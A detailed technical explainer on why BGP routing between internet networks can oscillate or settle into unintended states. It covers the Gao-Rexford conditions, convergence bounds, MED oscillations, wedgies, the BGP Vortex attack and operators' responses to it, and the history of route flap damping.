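### The cost of backup routes

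The export rule can cut off networks that still have working cables between them, as it did to C in the first example. Companies therefore make backup agreements. For example, two university campuses with different providers might peer and agree to carry each other's outside traffic if either campus's provider link fails. To do that, a campus must pass its peer's routes up to its own provider, which breaks the export rule.

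Gao, Griffin and Rexford showed in *Inherently Safe Backup Routing with BGP* how to allow such agreements safely. Any route that uses a backup link carries a mark from that link onward, and every network ranks marked routes below unmarked ones. Preferring customer routes among the marked ones can still cause a cycle, so each route also carries an "avoidance level", which rises with each additional backup link. Networks prefer lower levels, and prefer customer routes only among routes at the same level. This requires some coordination, because a network can't otherwise tell that a distant link is a backup.

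### Why two stable states are already too many

The Gao-Rexford conditions allow only one stable state. Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* that if a network has more than one stable state, some timing of updates will keep it switching routes forever. A looser rule that allowed several stable states therefore could not guarantee that the network would settle into one of them.

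The proof uses a state-transition graph, in which each point is a possible state of the network. A state records where every node currently sends its traffic and which route it has on record for each neighbour. The network moves between states when a node either chooses again from the routes its records show as available or updates its record of a neighbour's current route. A schedule of moves is fair if every possible move keeps happening, so no node permanently stops updating.

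Call the two stable states red and blue, and suppose that every fair schedule ends in one of them. Colour a point red if all fair schedules from it end in red, blue if they all end in blue, and purple if either is still possible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The starting point, before the destination has announced itself, is purple. A schedule can build either set of stable routes outward from the destination.
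2. From any purple point, a schedule can include any given move and still end at a purple point. Suppose that this fails for some move *a*, so that *a* always decides the outcome, and that making it now leads to red. Some other series of moves leads from the same point to blue. Somewhere along that series is a move *b* such that making *a* just before *b* leads to red and making it just after leads to blue. But the two orders arrive at the same point, if necessary after repeating one of the moves, and that point can't be both red and blue.
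3. A schedule can therefore include every move, over and over, without leaving the purple points. There are finitely many of them, so it eventually returns to one it has visited. Repeating that loop forever is a fair schedule that never settles, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees that at least one fair schedule produces an oscillation, but it doesn't establish how likely that schedule is. The one that keeps A and B oscillating is unlikely to last. The theorem's converse is false, since NAUGHTY GADGET can cycle even though it has only one stable state. Even so, a rule that guarantees safety must exclude every set of policies with two stable states, including those that would almost always settle quickly in practice.

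### How long settling takes

A guarantee that routes will settle is of limited use if settling takes too long. Sami and colleagues measure time in phases, in each of which every node hears from all its neighbours and then chooses a route at least once. A phase therefore lasts as long as the slowest node needs.

In a network of *n* nodes without a dispute wheel, at least one more node settles permanently in each phase, so the network needs at most *n* phases. It can need that many even under the Gao-Rexford conditions. In one example, the destination is a customer of every node, and each numbered node is a customer of the next. Each node from 2 onwards prefers the two-link route through the node before it to its own direct link, and ranks longer routes last. While node 1 is offline, node 2 uses its direct link, node 3 goes through node 2, node 4 uses its direct link, and so on alternately.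 When node 1 returns, node 2 switches to the route through it, so node 3 switches to its direct link and node 4 to the route through node 3. The change spreads by one node per phase, although no stable route has more than two links.

This example needs a very tall hierarchy. If networks also rank peers above providers, and the longest chain from customer to provider has *h* links, all routes settle within 2*h* + 2 phases. Customer routes take up to *h* + 1 phases to spread up the hierarchy, peer routes take one more, and provider routes take another *h* to spread back down. Sami and colleagues put the longest chain on the internet at around five links, which gives a limit of about 12 phases for tens of thousands of networks.

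Convergence can be much slower when measured in individual route changes instead of phases. Sami and colleagues cite work by Howard Karloff showing that an adversarial order of updates can force exponentially many changes, even when every network picks the lowest-cost route.

### What free export costs in ranking

In *Implications of Autonomy for the Expressiveness of Policy Routing* (2005), Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan instead assumed that operators must be free to show or hide routes as their contracts require, without coordinating, and asked how freely operators could then rank routes.

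A 2001 dispute illustrates an objection to the Gao-Rexford conditions. The carrier PSINet ended its peering with AboveNet, which lost access to PSINet's customers. AboveNet then paid Verio, a peer of PSINet, to carry traffic to those customers only. This required Verio to pass PSINet's routes to AboveNet, which the export rule allows only if AboveNet is a customer. The preference rule therefore also required Verio to rank AboveNet's own routes above any alternatives, even though the contract covered only which routes Verio would share.

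One natural restriction is to rank routes only by the neighbour that offers them. Without export filters, at least one stable state always exists under this restriction, but Feamster and colleagues showed that the network can still cycle, and that filters can remove the stable state altogether. For example, if three networks in a ring each prefer to reach a destination through the next network rather than by their own direct link, and none passes on indirect routes, the result is BAD GADGET, which has no stable state.

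They also tried giving each link a cost. A network adds the cost of its first link to a fraction *δ* of the total cost of the remaining links, and prefers the lowest result. With *δ* = 1 this is ordinary shortest-path routing, which is safe. With any *δ* between 0 and 1, some choice of costs leaves the network with no stable state. Take *δ* = 0.5, and let direct links to the origin cost 1 and links round a ring of three cost 0.4:

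| Route | Perceived cost at *δ* = 0.5 | Cost at *δ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Through one neighbour | 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Through both neighbours | 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 1) = 1.1 | 1.8 |

With the discount, each network prefers a route through one neighbour to its direct route, as in BAD GADGET. At full cost, all three choose their direct routes and keep using them.

Feamster and colleagues prove their main theorems for any rule that accepts or rejects each operator's ranking of paths separately, treats all networks alike, and never forces an operator to reorder existing paths because new networks have joined. If such a rule accepts even one ranking that puts a path above another that is at least two links shorter, some combination of accepted rankings and export filters can make routes cycle forever, even if networks update one at a time on current information. If the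 preferred path is only one link longer, they prove that some accepted set of rankings contains a dispute wheel, which may not cause oscillation.

The proof gives every network in a ring the same preference. A rule that treats all networks alike must allow that preference for all of them if it allows it for one, and export filters can hide every route outside the ring. In BAD GADGET, the simplest case, three networks each prefer a two-link path to a direct one. B has the same preference when it makes the ordinary choice to reach D through its paying customer A instead of over its own direct cable. A rule that guarantees safety under free export would therefore have to forbid this preference, leaving operators with little more than shortest-path routing.

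These theorems limit what anyone can guarantee by checking operators separately. A particular network may be safe even if some of its operators prefer long paths, but confirming this requires checking all the operators' policies together.

Feamster and colleagues suggest letting operators set weights on their own links while routers add up the weights along each path. Routing would then settle for any given set of weights. Feamster and colleagues expect some oscillation to return on a slower timescale, as operators who dislike the result change their weights. They consider this the right tradeoff because routers would settle quickly and people would deal with the conflicts. This works only if whoever adjusts the weights does so much more slowly than the routers settle.

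### Choosing a route for each neighbour

All these results assume that a network picks one best route and offers each neighbour that route or nothing. In neighbour-specific BGP, the design by Wang and colleagues, a router instead chooses a separate route for each neighbour from those it may export to that neighbour.

In the second row of the BAD GADGET table, node 3 pays both node 1 and node 2. In ordinary BGP, node 3 stops offering node 2 its direct route whenever it switches to the route through node 1, which keeps the cycle going. In the new design, node 3 sends its own traffic through node 1 but continues to offer node 2 the direct route. Node 2 therefore keeps its preferred route, and the cycle stops.

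Wang and colleagues prove that the export and hierarchy rules are then enough to guarantee one stable state, so operators no longer have to prefer routes through customers. A network chooses the route it offers a provider or peer only from its customers' routes, so a provider's route can't displace that offer. In ordinary BGP, the preference rule prevents this displacement. Dropping either of the two remaining rules can still leave the routing system with no stable state.

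A single stable state also prevents traffic from staying on a backup provider after the main line recovers. Networks could adopt the design one at a time, as long as those still using ordinary BGP preferred routes through their customers. Operators could sell different kinds of routes, such as the fastest to a gaming company and the most secure to a bank.

The design adds work inside each network, because routers must forward traffic from different neighbours along different paths and share more routes internally. In a shorter account of the design, Wang and colleagues estimate that the number of routes at most doubles if a network has two classes of export policy, and that existing routers have the necessary forwarding features.

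### Do incentives keep operators within the rules?

BGP doesn't enforce any of the Gao-Rexford conditions. Gao and Rexford suggested that commercial practice "might well explain" why nobody had yet seen routing on the live internet fail to settle. An operator makes or saves money by preferring routes through its customers and by refusing to carry traffic for free, whatever other operators do. This is a large advantage over a shortest-path rule, under which operators have to give up profitable routes and stability is guaranteed only if they all do so.

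Operators can also gain by lying. Wang and colleagues describe a provider that shows one of its two customers a less attractive route than the one it uses, so that the other customer sends its traffic to the provider directly. They argue on economic grounds, without a formal proof, that such lies are unlikely to threaten stability, because operators still have no reason to break the export or hierarchy rules.

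The incentive explanation is convincing for the export rule, less so for the preference rule, and weakest for the hierarchy rule. Some operators in the survey by Gill and colleagues did not always prefer customers, and congestion or a backup agreement can make another ranking more profitable. No company wants to be its own indirect provider, but a loop can form without any company choosing it, because each signs a single contract that makes sense on its own. Loops are rare because small networks buy from larger ones, a feature of this market that AI agents may not share.

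The internet's stability doesn't show whether operators follow these conditions, because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. Operators could break them often without causing an oscillation, as long as the resulting dispute wheels were harmless or the timings that trigger oscillation were rare.

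## Has the real internet oscillated, and can it still?

Routes on the internet keep changing, and it is hard to find out why. An update message shows that a network has changed its path, but not whether a cable failed, an operator changed a setting, or several operators' rankings conflict. Six years after Varadhan and colleagues showed that a policy-driven cycle was possible, Griffin and colleagues noted that researchers had measured plenty of instability in BGP, but nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of it.

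### Telling an oscillation from a fault

Most route switching stops by itself. This transient oscillation can happen without any conflict between policies. When a link fails, routers try one alternative after another, and some of those alternatives depend on the same failed link. *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence*, an early measurement study, found that routers could take tens of minutes to agree on new routes after a fault, and that connections failed intermittently during that time.

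Wu, Mao and colleagues (2005), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for switching that did not stop. They collected eight weeks of updates from a large carrier's border routers in 2004. If two updates about the same block of addresses arrived less than 70 seconds apart, they counted them as part of one event, and they flagged any event that lasted more than ten minutes. Over 99% of events ended within a few hundred seconds. About 23 blocks a day kept changing for longer, and those few blocks produced 15.2% of all the update messages. Wu and colleagues then looked for the causes:

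| Cause | Share of the persistent flapping | Share of all updates |
|---|---|---|
| A link or BGP session that kept failing | 3% | 0.5% |
| An oscillation involving the MED attribute | 18.3% | 2.8% |
| A neighbouring network that kept announcing and withdrawing the route | 78.6% | 11.9% |

The failing links are ordinary equipment trouble and the MED cases are true persistent oscillations, but the largest group remains unexplained. Wu and colleagues could explain why the carrier's filters had let these updates through, but not why the neighbours kept sending them. A neighbour may have had a loose cable, or a ring of networks beyond it may have been oscillating because their route preferences conflicted. To tell which, the carrier would have needed to know how networks it had no contract with ranked their routes.

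The best-documented oscillations therefore come from inside single networks, where one operator can read every router's configuration. This may be partly because engineers can observe oscillations more easily there.

### A cycle inside one network

Large networks often connect to the same neighbour in several cities. The neighbour can attach a number, called the multi-exit discriminator (MED), to each announcement to indicate where it would like to receive traffic. Routers prefer lower numbers. They normally compare MEDs only between routes from the same neighbour, because different companies' numbers have no common scale. If routes from different neighbours tie on local preference and path length, a router typically picks the one whose exit is nearest within its own network.

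A large network also has too many routers for each to exchange routes with all the others, so many operators divide them into groups and have one router in each group, the route reflector, exchange routes with the other groups. A reflector passes on only the route it currently uses, the same restriction that keeps BAD GADGET oscillating.

McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002) described in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* how these two features can combine into a cycle. Their example has two reflectors, called West and East here, and two neighbouring networks, M and N, that offer equally long paths to the same destination. M connects to both reflectors' groups, and N only to West's.

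| Route | Where it enters | MED | Cost from West | Cost from East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | M's link in East's group | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| M1 | M's link in West's group | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| N | N's link in West's group | 10 | 5 | 6 |

M0 beats M1 on MED, whatever the costs. N has to be compared with the other two on cost. The reflectors then go round like this:

1. West knows M1 and N. It picks M1, which costs 4 against 5, and tells East.
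2. East knows M0 and M1. It picks M0 for its lower MED and tells West.
3. West now knows all three. M0 eliminates M1 on MED, and N beats M0 on cost, 5 against 13. West picks N and tells East, which replaces its earlier announcement of M1.
4. East knows M0 and N. It picks N, which costs 6 against 12, and withdraws M0.
5. West is left with M1 and N, as in step 1.

West picks M1 over N when M0 is absent, and N over M1 when M0 is present, even though it never uses M0. No fixed set of scores for the three routes could produce those choices, so the basic stable paths problem can't describe West.

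Engineers saw this cycle in real networks. In *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, a mailing-list exchange from March 2002, McPherson reported knowing of "more than a few" affected operators and suspected that others would find it if they looked. Another participant's routing table was changing about a thousand times a minute, and they suspected the same cause. Wu and colleagues found that the cycle accounted for 2.8% of all updates at one carrier. The IETF, which publishes the BGP standard, later stated in RFC 7964 that MED was central to virtually all known persistent oscillations inside networks, apart from a few artificial examples.

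For networks with reflectors, McPherson and colleagues preferred to make links between groups cost more than links within them. In the example, the link between West and East costs 1. If it cost 20, N would cost East 25 in step 4, so East would keep M0 and the switching would stop. An operator can make this change alone. But McPherson and colleagues thought it unreasonable to rely on careful network design in the long run, because a protocol should not oscillate under its default settings.

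A single network's own policies can still make its routes flap. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Astragalus*, describe a case at a large cloud provider, where a lowered local preference caused routes to flap after engineers added new switches. Their repair tool searches the network's configurations for suspicious lines, tries small changes and simulates the result. It found valid repairs for seven recent incidents or unwanted changes in the provider's network, each in under six minutes. The tool needs all the relevant configurations in one place, and nobody has those for the whole internet.

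### Settling in the wrong place

Routing can also cause problems for an operator after it settles. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) uses the name "wedgie" for a stable state that nobody intended and that is hard to leave. Wedgies can occur in practice when routing has two possible stable states.

In the simplest example, a company pays two providers, Main and Backup, and wants traffic to arrive through Main unless that line fails. Backup pays a larger network, Carrier, which peers with Main. The company attaches a label called a community to the route it announces to Backup. Backup's routers give routes with this label a low local preference, so they use them only as a last resort. Backup therefore sends traffic to the company through Carrier and Main, as intended.

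Then the line between Main and the company fails. Backup starts using its direct line and announces that route to Carrier, which passes it to Main. Traffic keeps flowing, again as intended. But when engineers repair the line, Carrier has two routes to the company, one through its customer Backup and one through its peer Main. It prefers the customer route, so it never announces the route through Main to Backup. Traffic from both networks keeps arriving on the backup line. Carrier and Backup form a DISAGREE, and the failure has moved them to its other stable state.

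The company can restore the intended state only by deliberately cutting the backup line while it is carrying traffic. Other arrangements are harder to undo:

- With two backup providers, the company may have to cut both backup lines at the same moment, though only one of them is carrying the traffic. If it cuts just that one, the traffic moves to the other.
- A company may use each of two lines as the main line for half its addresses and as the backup for the other half. After a failure between two distant carriers, resetting any one connection may not help. The company has to withdraw all its backup routes, run without a backup for a time that it can't calculate in advance, and then announce them again.

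Griffin and Huston conclude that no single administrator has enough local information to identify the cause of an unintended stable state or work out how to fix it. Their memo describes configurations rather than dated incidents, so it doesn't show how often these states occur. Griffin and Huston expected them to become more common as networks interconnected more densely and labels could express more.

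### BGP Vortex

The backup label breaks the Gao-Rexford preference rule, but many carriers offer such labels anyway because customers want to influence where their traffic arrives. In *BGP Vortex*, Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2025) showed that these labels can cause worse problems than leaving traffic on the wrong line.

A BGP vortex works on the same principle as BAD GADGET. A customer can attach one kind of label that makes a carrier rank the customer's route below routes from its peers, and another that limits which of those peers receive the route. If three carriers peer with one another, share a customer and honour both kinds of label, the customer can give them circular preferences that have no stable state. The carriers then switch routes endlessly, and each switch sends update messages to their own customers, who pass them on to theirs. The customer needs only three valid announcements,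 so security systems that look for forged routes don't stop it. Stöger (2026), in *BGP Vortex*, an Internet Society article, adds that a vortex could also arise by accident.

This weakens the argument that commercial interest keeps operators within the rules. Carriers that follow the preference rule by default also let customers switch it off, and each carrier can reasonably allow this without knowing which labels the same customer has sent to other carriers.

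The published figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 21 of the 30 largest networks support both kinds of label | Survey of public information |
| 340 possible vortices, 30.4% of the trios of mutual peers considered | Calculation from a 2024 map of commercial ties |
| About 96% of all networks would receive the extra messages | The same calculation, if every vortex ran at once |
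| 5,281 to 32,040 messages a second at a typical affected network | Messages per round multiplied by rounds per second |
| New routes delayed by up to 40 seconds, outages of about 37 seconds | Laboratory test |

The 96% figure is the share of networks that the messages would reach, and those networks wouldn't necessarily lose their connections. It assumes that someone sets off all the vortices together and that the map of commercial ties, which researchers have to infer from public data, is accurate. The message rates are estimates too. Stöger and colleagues calculated that the median affected network would receive 801 updates each time the vortices completed a round, and multiplied this by 6.6 to 40 rounds a second.

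Stöger and colleagues measured the delays and outages on a small test network of virtual machines, isolated from the internet. According to their instructions for repeating the work, four machines formed the vortex and three others simulated the surrounding networks, with one or two processor cores available for the test and up to 5,000 oscillating blocks of addresses. In separate tests, router software from Cisco and two open-source packages, BIRD and FRR, all oscillated. The experiments show that real router software can oscillate under policies that large carriers accept, but they don't show whether a vortex has ever formed on the live internet or how carriers' own equipment would behave in one.

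### The network operators' reply

In October 2025, Martin Tonusoo posted about the paper on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), where engineers discuss problems on live networks. Most people who replied to his post, *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack*, were unimpressed.

Tom Beecher called the attack theoretically possible but highly implausible, because an attacker would have to pay for connections to three particular networks just to slow routing down. He also said that the test machines were far weaker than carriers' routers and ran less optimised software, and that real routers bundle many changes into one message. Matthew Petach replied that cost was a weaker objection than it looked, because the paper's appendix describes how an attacker could get the same effect through a cheaper, indirect connection. Tonusoo added that routers can't always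 bundle the changes.

Petach objected to the comparison with normal traffic. Stöger and colleagues compared their estimated rates with an average of 2.3 updates a second at one observation point, but an average on a quiet day is a poor guide to what a router can handle. Petach wrote that when a connection to a major provider drops and returns, a core router has to process over a million updates within minutes, and any router that couldn't manage 200,000 a minute would regularly be in trouble.

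This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that routers would be fine. 200,000 a minute is about 3,300 a second, and the estimates for a full set of vortices are 1.6 to 10 times that. A vortex would also keep going, whereas a returning connection causes a single burst.

Tonusoo tried to reproduce the delays. With BIRD on every router, the vortex formed and generated well over 10,000 messages a second, yet ordinary routes still got through within a few hundred milliseconds. Delays of more than ten seconds appeared only after Tonusoo switched the receiving router to FRR, the software Stöger and colleagues had used there. Petach suspected the test's logging. Stöger and colleagues had timed each route by when it appeared in FRR's log, and detailed logging can lag behind the actual routing and slow the router down. Tonusoo confirmed that the published configurations included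 logging that is uncommon on live routers, but nobody in the thread established how much of the delay it caused.

Job Snijders asked why operators couldn't simply make routers wait a second or two between updates. Tonusoo tested this by putting a Juniper hardware router into the ring. With a one-second wait, the router's message rate fell from about 5,900 a second to 1,700, but the carriers kept switching routes. Ordinary routes arrived within 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, even with FRR at the receiving end.

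These replies greatly weaken the case that a vortex would cause long outages, because the delays depend on the software and a short wait removes most of them. But nobody in the thread disputed that the cycle exists, and Tonusoo reproduced it. Petach thought something like it "probably takes place all the time" because of inconsistent policies, but offered no documented case. Nick Hilliard thought the problem deserved an alarm on router processors and perhaps a counter for route changes, "but not much more".

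There was also some disagreement about the fix. Stöger and colleagues advise carriers to stop accepting labels that push a customer's route below a peer's. That would end the priority inversion but take away a tool that customers use for backup lines. Tonusoo found in public data for three large carriers that few routes had both kinds of label, and suggested accepting either kind alone but refusing the combination. This would affect customers less and would block the vortex as described, but it would not restore the preference rule, so wedgies would remain possible.

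### How stable is routing now?

By the usual measures, internet routing is working well. APNIC Labs' *BGP Updates in 2025*, Geoff Huston's annual report, tracks the updates that reach one observation point. The number of IPv4 blocks has quadrupled since 2011, to about 1.2 million, while daily withdrawals have risen only from 15,000–20,000 to 18,000–25,000. After a change, an unstable IPv4 block takes 20 to 50 seconds on average to reach a stable route. Huston concludes that the pattern of updates is "not a source of any great concern at this point in time".

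The remaining instability is concentrated in a few places. In December 2025, under 5% of the unstable IPv4 blocks produced half of all updates, and 50 networks were the source of a third. Some of these blocks stayed highly unstable for weeks, which looks more like a bad configuration than a series of accidents. The counts also give a rough upper limit on endless cycling. A block whose route changed once a minute would produce 1,440 updates a day, so the roughly 720,000 updates from APNIC's quiet day in May 2025 could come from at most about 500 such blocks. Slower cycles, or cycles that never reach the observation point, could be more common.

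Huston thinks policy causes much of the remaining instability. About 70% of IPv4 updates that revise an existing route report a change somewhere along the AS path, and changes seem to result more from operators steering traffic than from destinations becoming unreachable. He considers it likely that much of the instability is BGP oscillating as networks' preferences for incoming and outgoing traffic conflict. This is an informed interpretation of the update totals, but nobody has traced those updates to particular dispute wheels, and most of the switching may be transient.

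Problems in the newer IPv6 network can go unnoticed for years. At the start of 2018, the share of IPv6 blocks that changed each day at APNIC's observation point jumped from about 10% to 20%, and stayed high until late 2022. Huston suspects an oscillation in one of the networks that supplied APNIC with routes. Operators pay less attention to IPv6, and users rarely notice when it fails because their devices switch to IPv4. The average IPv6 block now settles about as fast as an IPv4 one, although a very small number of networks still cause most of the updates.

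Huston is surprised by how few updates there are, given how densely networks now interconnect. The report's most likely explanation is a timer that makes routers wait, commonly for about 30 seconds, before they send another update about the same address block. A router may switch back and forth several times during the wait, but its neighbours receive an update only about the route it is using at the end.

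## Does slowing or suppressing changes cure an oscillation?

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms for stabilizing routes, but vendors have built only two into routers, according to Cereceda, But and Branch in *Experimental Observations and Analysis of BGP Route Flapping Dynamics*. One is the timer that Huston, writing for APNIC Labs, credits for the small number of updates. The other is route flap damping, which makes a router ignore a route for a while after it has changed too often. Both act on route changes regardless of what caused them.

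### A fixed wait between announcements

Engineers call the timer's setting, commonly 30 seconds, the minimum route advertisement interval (MRAI). It applies to announcements, and some routers also apply it to withdrawals.

The wait reduces the number of messages networks send after an ordinary failure, but it also makes routes take longer to settle, because each round of trying alternatives can take another 30 seconds. If *n* networks all link to one another and prefer short paths, they need at least *n* − 1 such rounds to find out that a destination can no longer be reached.

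Slowing messages does not remove a conflict between policies. In the three-node BAD GADGET, each node changes its route twice per round and announces both changes, so a 30-second timer between announcements stretches a round to at least a minute. The ring still passes through the same six states. Stöger and colleagues also expected the timer only to slow the BGP vortex. Job Snijders (2025) quotes their remark that it could help "by slowing down route oscillations", and the carriers kept switching in Tonusoo's test.

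It is unclear how many operators use the timer. Cereceda and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which most operators had disabled it, which seems to contradict Huston's explanation. Both could be right if most paths include at least one network that still uses the timer, because that network slows all the updates that pass through it.

### Penalties for changing too often

A fixed wait delays every route equally. To stop a badly flapping route, it would have to last tens of minutes or even hours, and healthy routes would wait just as long. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, therefore described a way to delay only routes with a bad recent history. The router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour and updates it as follows:

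1. Each change to the route adds a fixed amount to the penalty.
2. Between changes, the penalty halves every *H* minutes. If it starts at *P*₀, then after *t* minutes it is *P*(*t*) = *P*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*H*).
3. When the penalty rises above the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route, even if the route works.
4. When the penalty falls below a lower value, the reuse threshold, the router may use the route again.

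Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, list the default settings of the two main vendors:

| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for announcing the route again | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for a changed path or other attribute | 500 | 500 |
| Suppress threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
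| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
| Half-life | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

A route with penalty *P*₀ has to go *H* · log₂(*P*₀ / 750) minutes without another change for its penalty to fall to 750, where *H* is the penalty's half-life in minutes. With a half-life of 15 minutes, a penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30.

Suppose that a neighbour withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart, and announces it again each time. With Cisco's settings, the penalty develops like this:

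| Minute | Before the withdrawal | After it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | in use once announced again |
| 2 | 912 | 1,912 | in use once announced again |
| 4 | 1,743 | 2,743 | suppressed |
| 32 | – | 750 | usable again |

The neighbour's last announcement may arrive seconds after the third withdrawal, but the router ignores it for 28 minutes.

Damping never suppresses a route that flaps slowly enough. If a neighbour withdraws the route every *T* minutes, the penalty's successive peaks rise towards 1,000 / (1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*)), where *H* is the half-life in minutes. With Cisco's settings, the limit for *T* = 15 is exactly 2,000, the suppression threshold, so a route that fails every 15 minutes can go on doing so forever without being suppressed. Villamizar and colleagues give a similar example and advise a half-life considerably longer than the interval between flaps.

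### How one failure comes to look like many

The penalty identifies unstable routes reliably only if stable routes don't generate many messages. But Mao and colleagues showed that a single brief failure can produce enough messages to make routers some distance away suppress a healthy route.

In their main example, five networks all link to one another and prefer the shortest path. Node 1 has the only connection to the destination. A sixth network, X, links only to node 5. When node 1 loses its connection, it withdraws the route from everyone. But each of the others still remembers routes through its neighbours, such as (2 1) and (3 1), and can't tell that they all depend on the link that failed. Node 5 works through them and reports each choice to X, with 30 seconds between announcements:

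| Time | Message from node 5 to X | Penalty added at X (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | (5 2 1) | 500 |
| 30 seconds | (5 2 3 1) | 500 |
| 60 seconds | (5 3 4 2 1) | 500 |
| just after | withdrawal | 1,000 |

The total is just under 2,500, above Cisco's threshold. If node 1's connection now returns, node 5 announces a working route, but by the formula X ignores it until about 26 minutes after the withdrawal. With Juniper's settings, the renewed announcement adds another 1,000, taking the penalty past 3,000. In both cases, X's users can't reach the destination even though every link works, because X has no other connection. Mao and colleagues also produced this false suppression with real Cisco and Juniper routers in a laboratory network of four nodes.

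They then simulated larger networks. In each run, node 1 withdrew its route once and announced it again 500 seconds later, and they measured how long X then waited for a usable route. Routers took a random time of up to a second to process each message, and suppressed a route only after at least four changes, as operators' guidelines recommended. Without damping, X waited less than 30 seconds in fully linked networks of any size they tried. With damping, false suppression occurred in every run with five nodes, and in the largest networks X waited up to an hour, the longest suppression the settings allow.

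They also simulated a small piece of the real internet, with 50 runs for each setting:

| Setting | Average wait | Runs with false suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco defaults, 30-second MRAI | 243 seconds | 11 |
| MRAI cut to 5 seconds | 558 seconds | 26 |
| MRAI applied to withdrawals too | 410 seconds | 18 |
| Half the penalty for a changed path | 1.7 seconds | 0 |
| Routers don't send routes that the receiver would discard as loops | 2.0 seconds | 0 |
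| No damping | 1.7 seconds | 0 |

The second row shows how the two mechanisms interfere. When an operator shortens the MRAI to speed up settling, the network announces more intermediate routes, which raise the penalties at other networks. The two settings that solved the problem here did not solve it in a fully linked network of ten nodes, where X still waited more than 33 minutes with either one.

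More alternative routes can also make false suppression less common. In another layout, a chain of networks that all link to one hub, it became rarer beyond seven nodes and almost vanished beyond twelve, because the hub took so long to send its announcements that the misleading routes seldom had time to form.

These simulations treat each network as a single router and leave out export policies, which remove many of the alternative paths routers would otherwise try. To estimate how common the problem was, Mao and colleagues searched a day of public routing records for runs of at least four announcements with ever longer paths, ending in a withdrawal. They found 8,533 in one collection and 6,828 in another. Each could have triggered damping somewhere, though the records don't show whether it did. Some direct evidence comes from *Route Flap Damping* (2002), a message to an operators' mailing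 list in which an engineer reported seeing severe cases that July.

Mao and colleagues proposed a fix called selective damping. After a failure, routers searching for a replacement route work down their rankings, so each route they announce ranks lower than the last. When a route is flapping, the announcements alternate between better and worse. In selective damping, senders mark each announcement as better or worse than the one before, and receivers penalise only changes of direction. In simulations this removed the false suppression, and routers let through at most eight extra messages before suppressing a route that was really flapping. But the method requires every network to reveal a little of its private ranking to its neighbours.

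### What operators did with damping

Damping began as a response to router crashes. In the early 1990s, a single unreliable line could send withdrawals to every core router on the internet, and the processors of the time sometimes crashed under the load. A crashed router drops its connections, which creates more updates and can crash other routers. Villamizar and colleagues warned that this could become a lasting oscillation and wrote that operators had already seen such cases. Damping can stop this kind of oscillation because the messages themselves keep it going.

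Operators were therefore keen to use route-flap damping. RIPE, a forum for network operators centred on Europe, published recommended settings in *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendation for coordinated route-flap damping parameters* (Barber, Doran and colleagues, 1998), which called on all internet providers to apply them. RIPE wanted common settings because problems are hard to diagnose when one network suppresses a route that another accepts. Many providers didn't follow the advice closely. According to *Route Flap Damping History*, a training slide from AfNOG, the African network operators' group, they switched on the vendors' defaults, which were too severe.

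RIPE reversed its position in 2006. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route-flap Damping*, advised providers not to use damping with the software then available, and wrote that "the cure has become worse than the disease". They advised this because routers had become fast enough to handle the updates and the evidence of false suppression had grown. In one measured case, a single withdrawal caused 41 BGP events a few networks away, partly because routers from different vendors wait different lengths of time before passing on updates. Neither providers nor vendors had shown any interest in selective damping.

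The next revision kept the algorithm and raised the threshold. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, relied on a week of measurements from 2010, in which 3% of address blocks caused 36% of updates. They wanted to suppress only the worst of these, and recommended a threshold of at least 6,000. The IETF adopted similar advice the following year, when Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, added a threshold of 12,000 for cautious operators. The same measurements show what each choice gives up:

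| Suppress threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Share of the table | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares 90% of the blocks and keeps two fifths of the reduction, but it also lets more real flapping through. With Cisco's penalties, a route that fails every three minutes passes 2,000 on its third withdrawal and 6,000 only on its eleventh, half an hour after the first. It never reaches 12,000. Pelsser and colleagues call the new settings "not a panacea".

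The document also told vendors to leave the old defaults in place, because changing them could disrupt networks that relied on them. Operators who never looked at the setting therefore kept the threshold of 2,000, which the document calls overly aggressive.

The number of such operators was unknown until Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) measured it in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*. They announced and withdrew test addresses in rapid bursts, then stopped and recorded when the final announcement reached many points on the internet. It arrived late if a network on the path was damping. A late arrival identifies the path but not the network responsible, so they combined results from many overlapping paths. If network *i* leaves a share *q*ᵢ of routes undamped, the probability that a path shows no damping is the product of the *q*ᵢ along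 it, and a computer can search for the values that best fit the results from all the paths.

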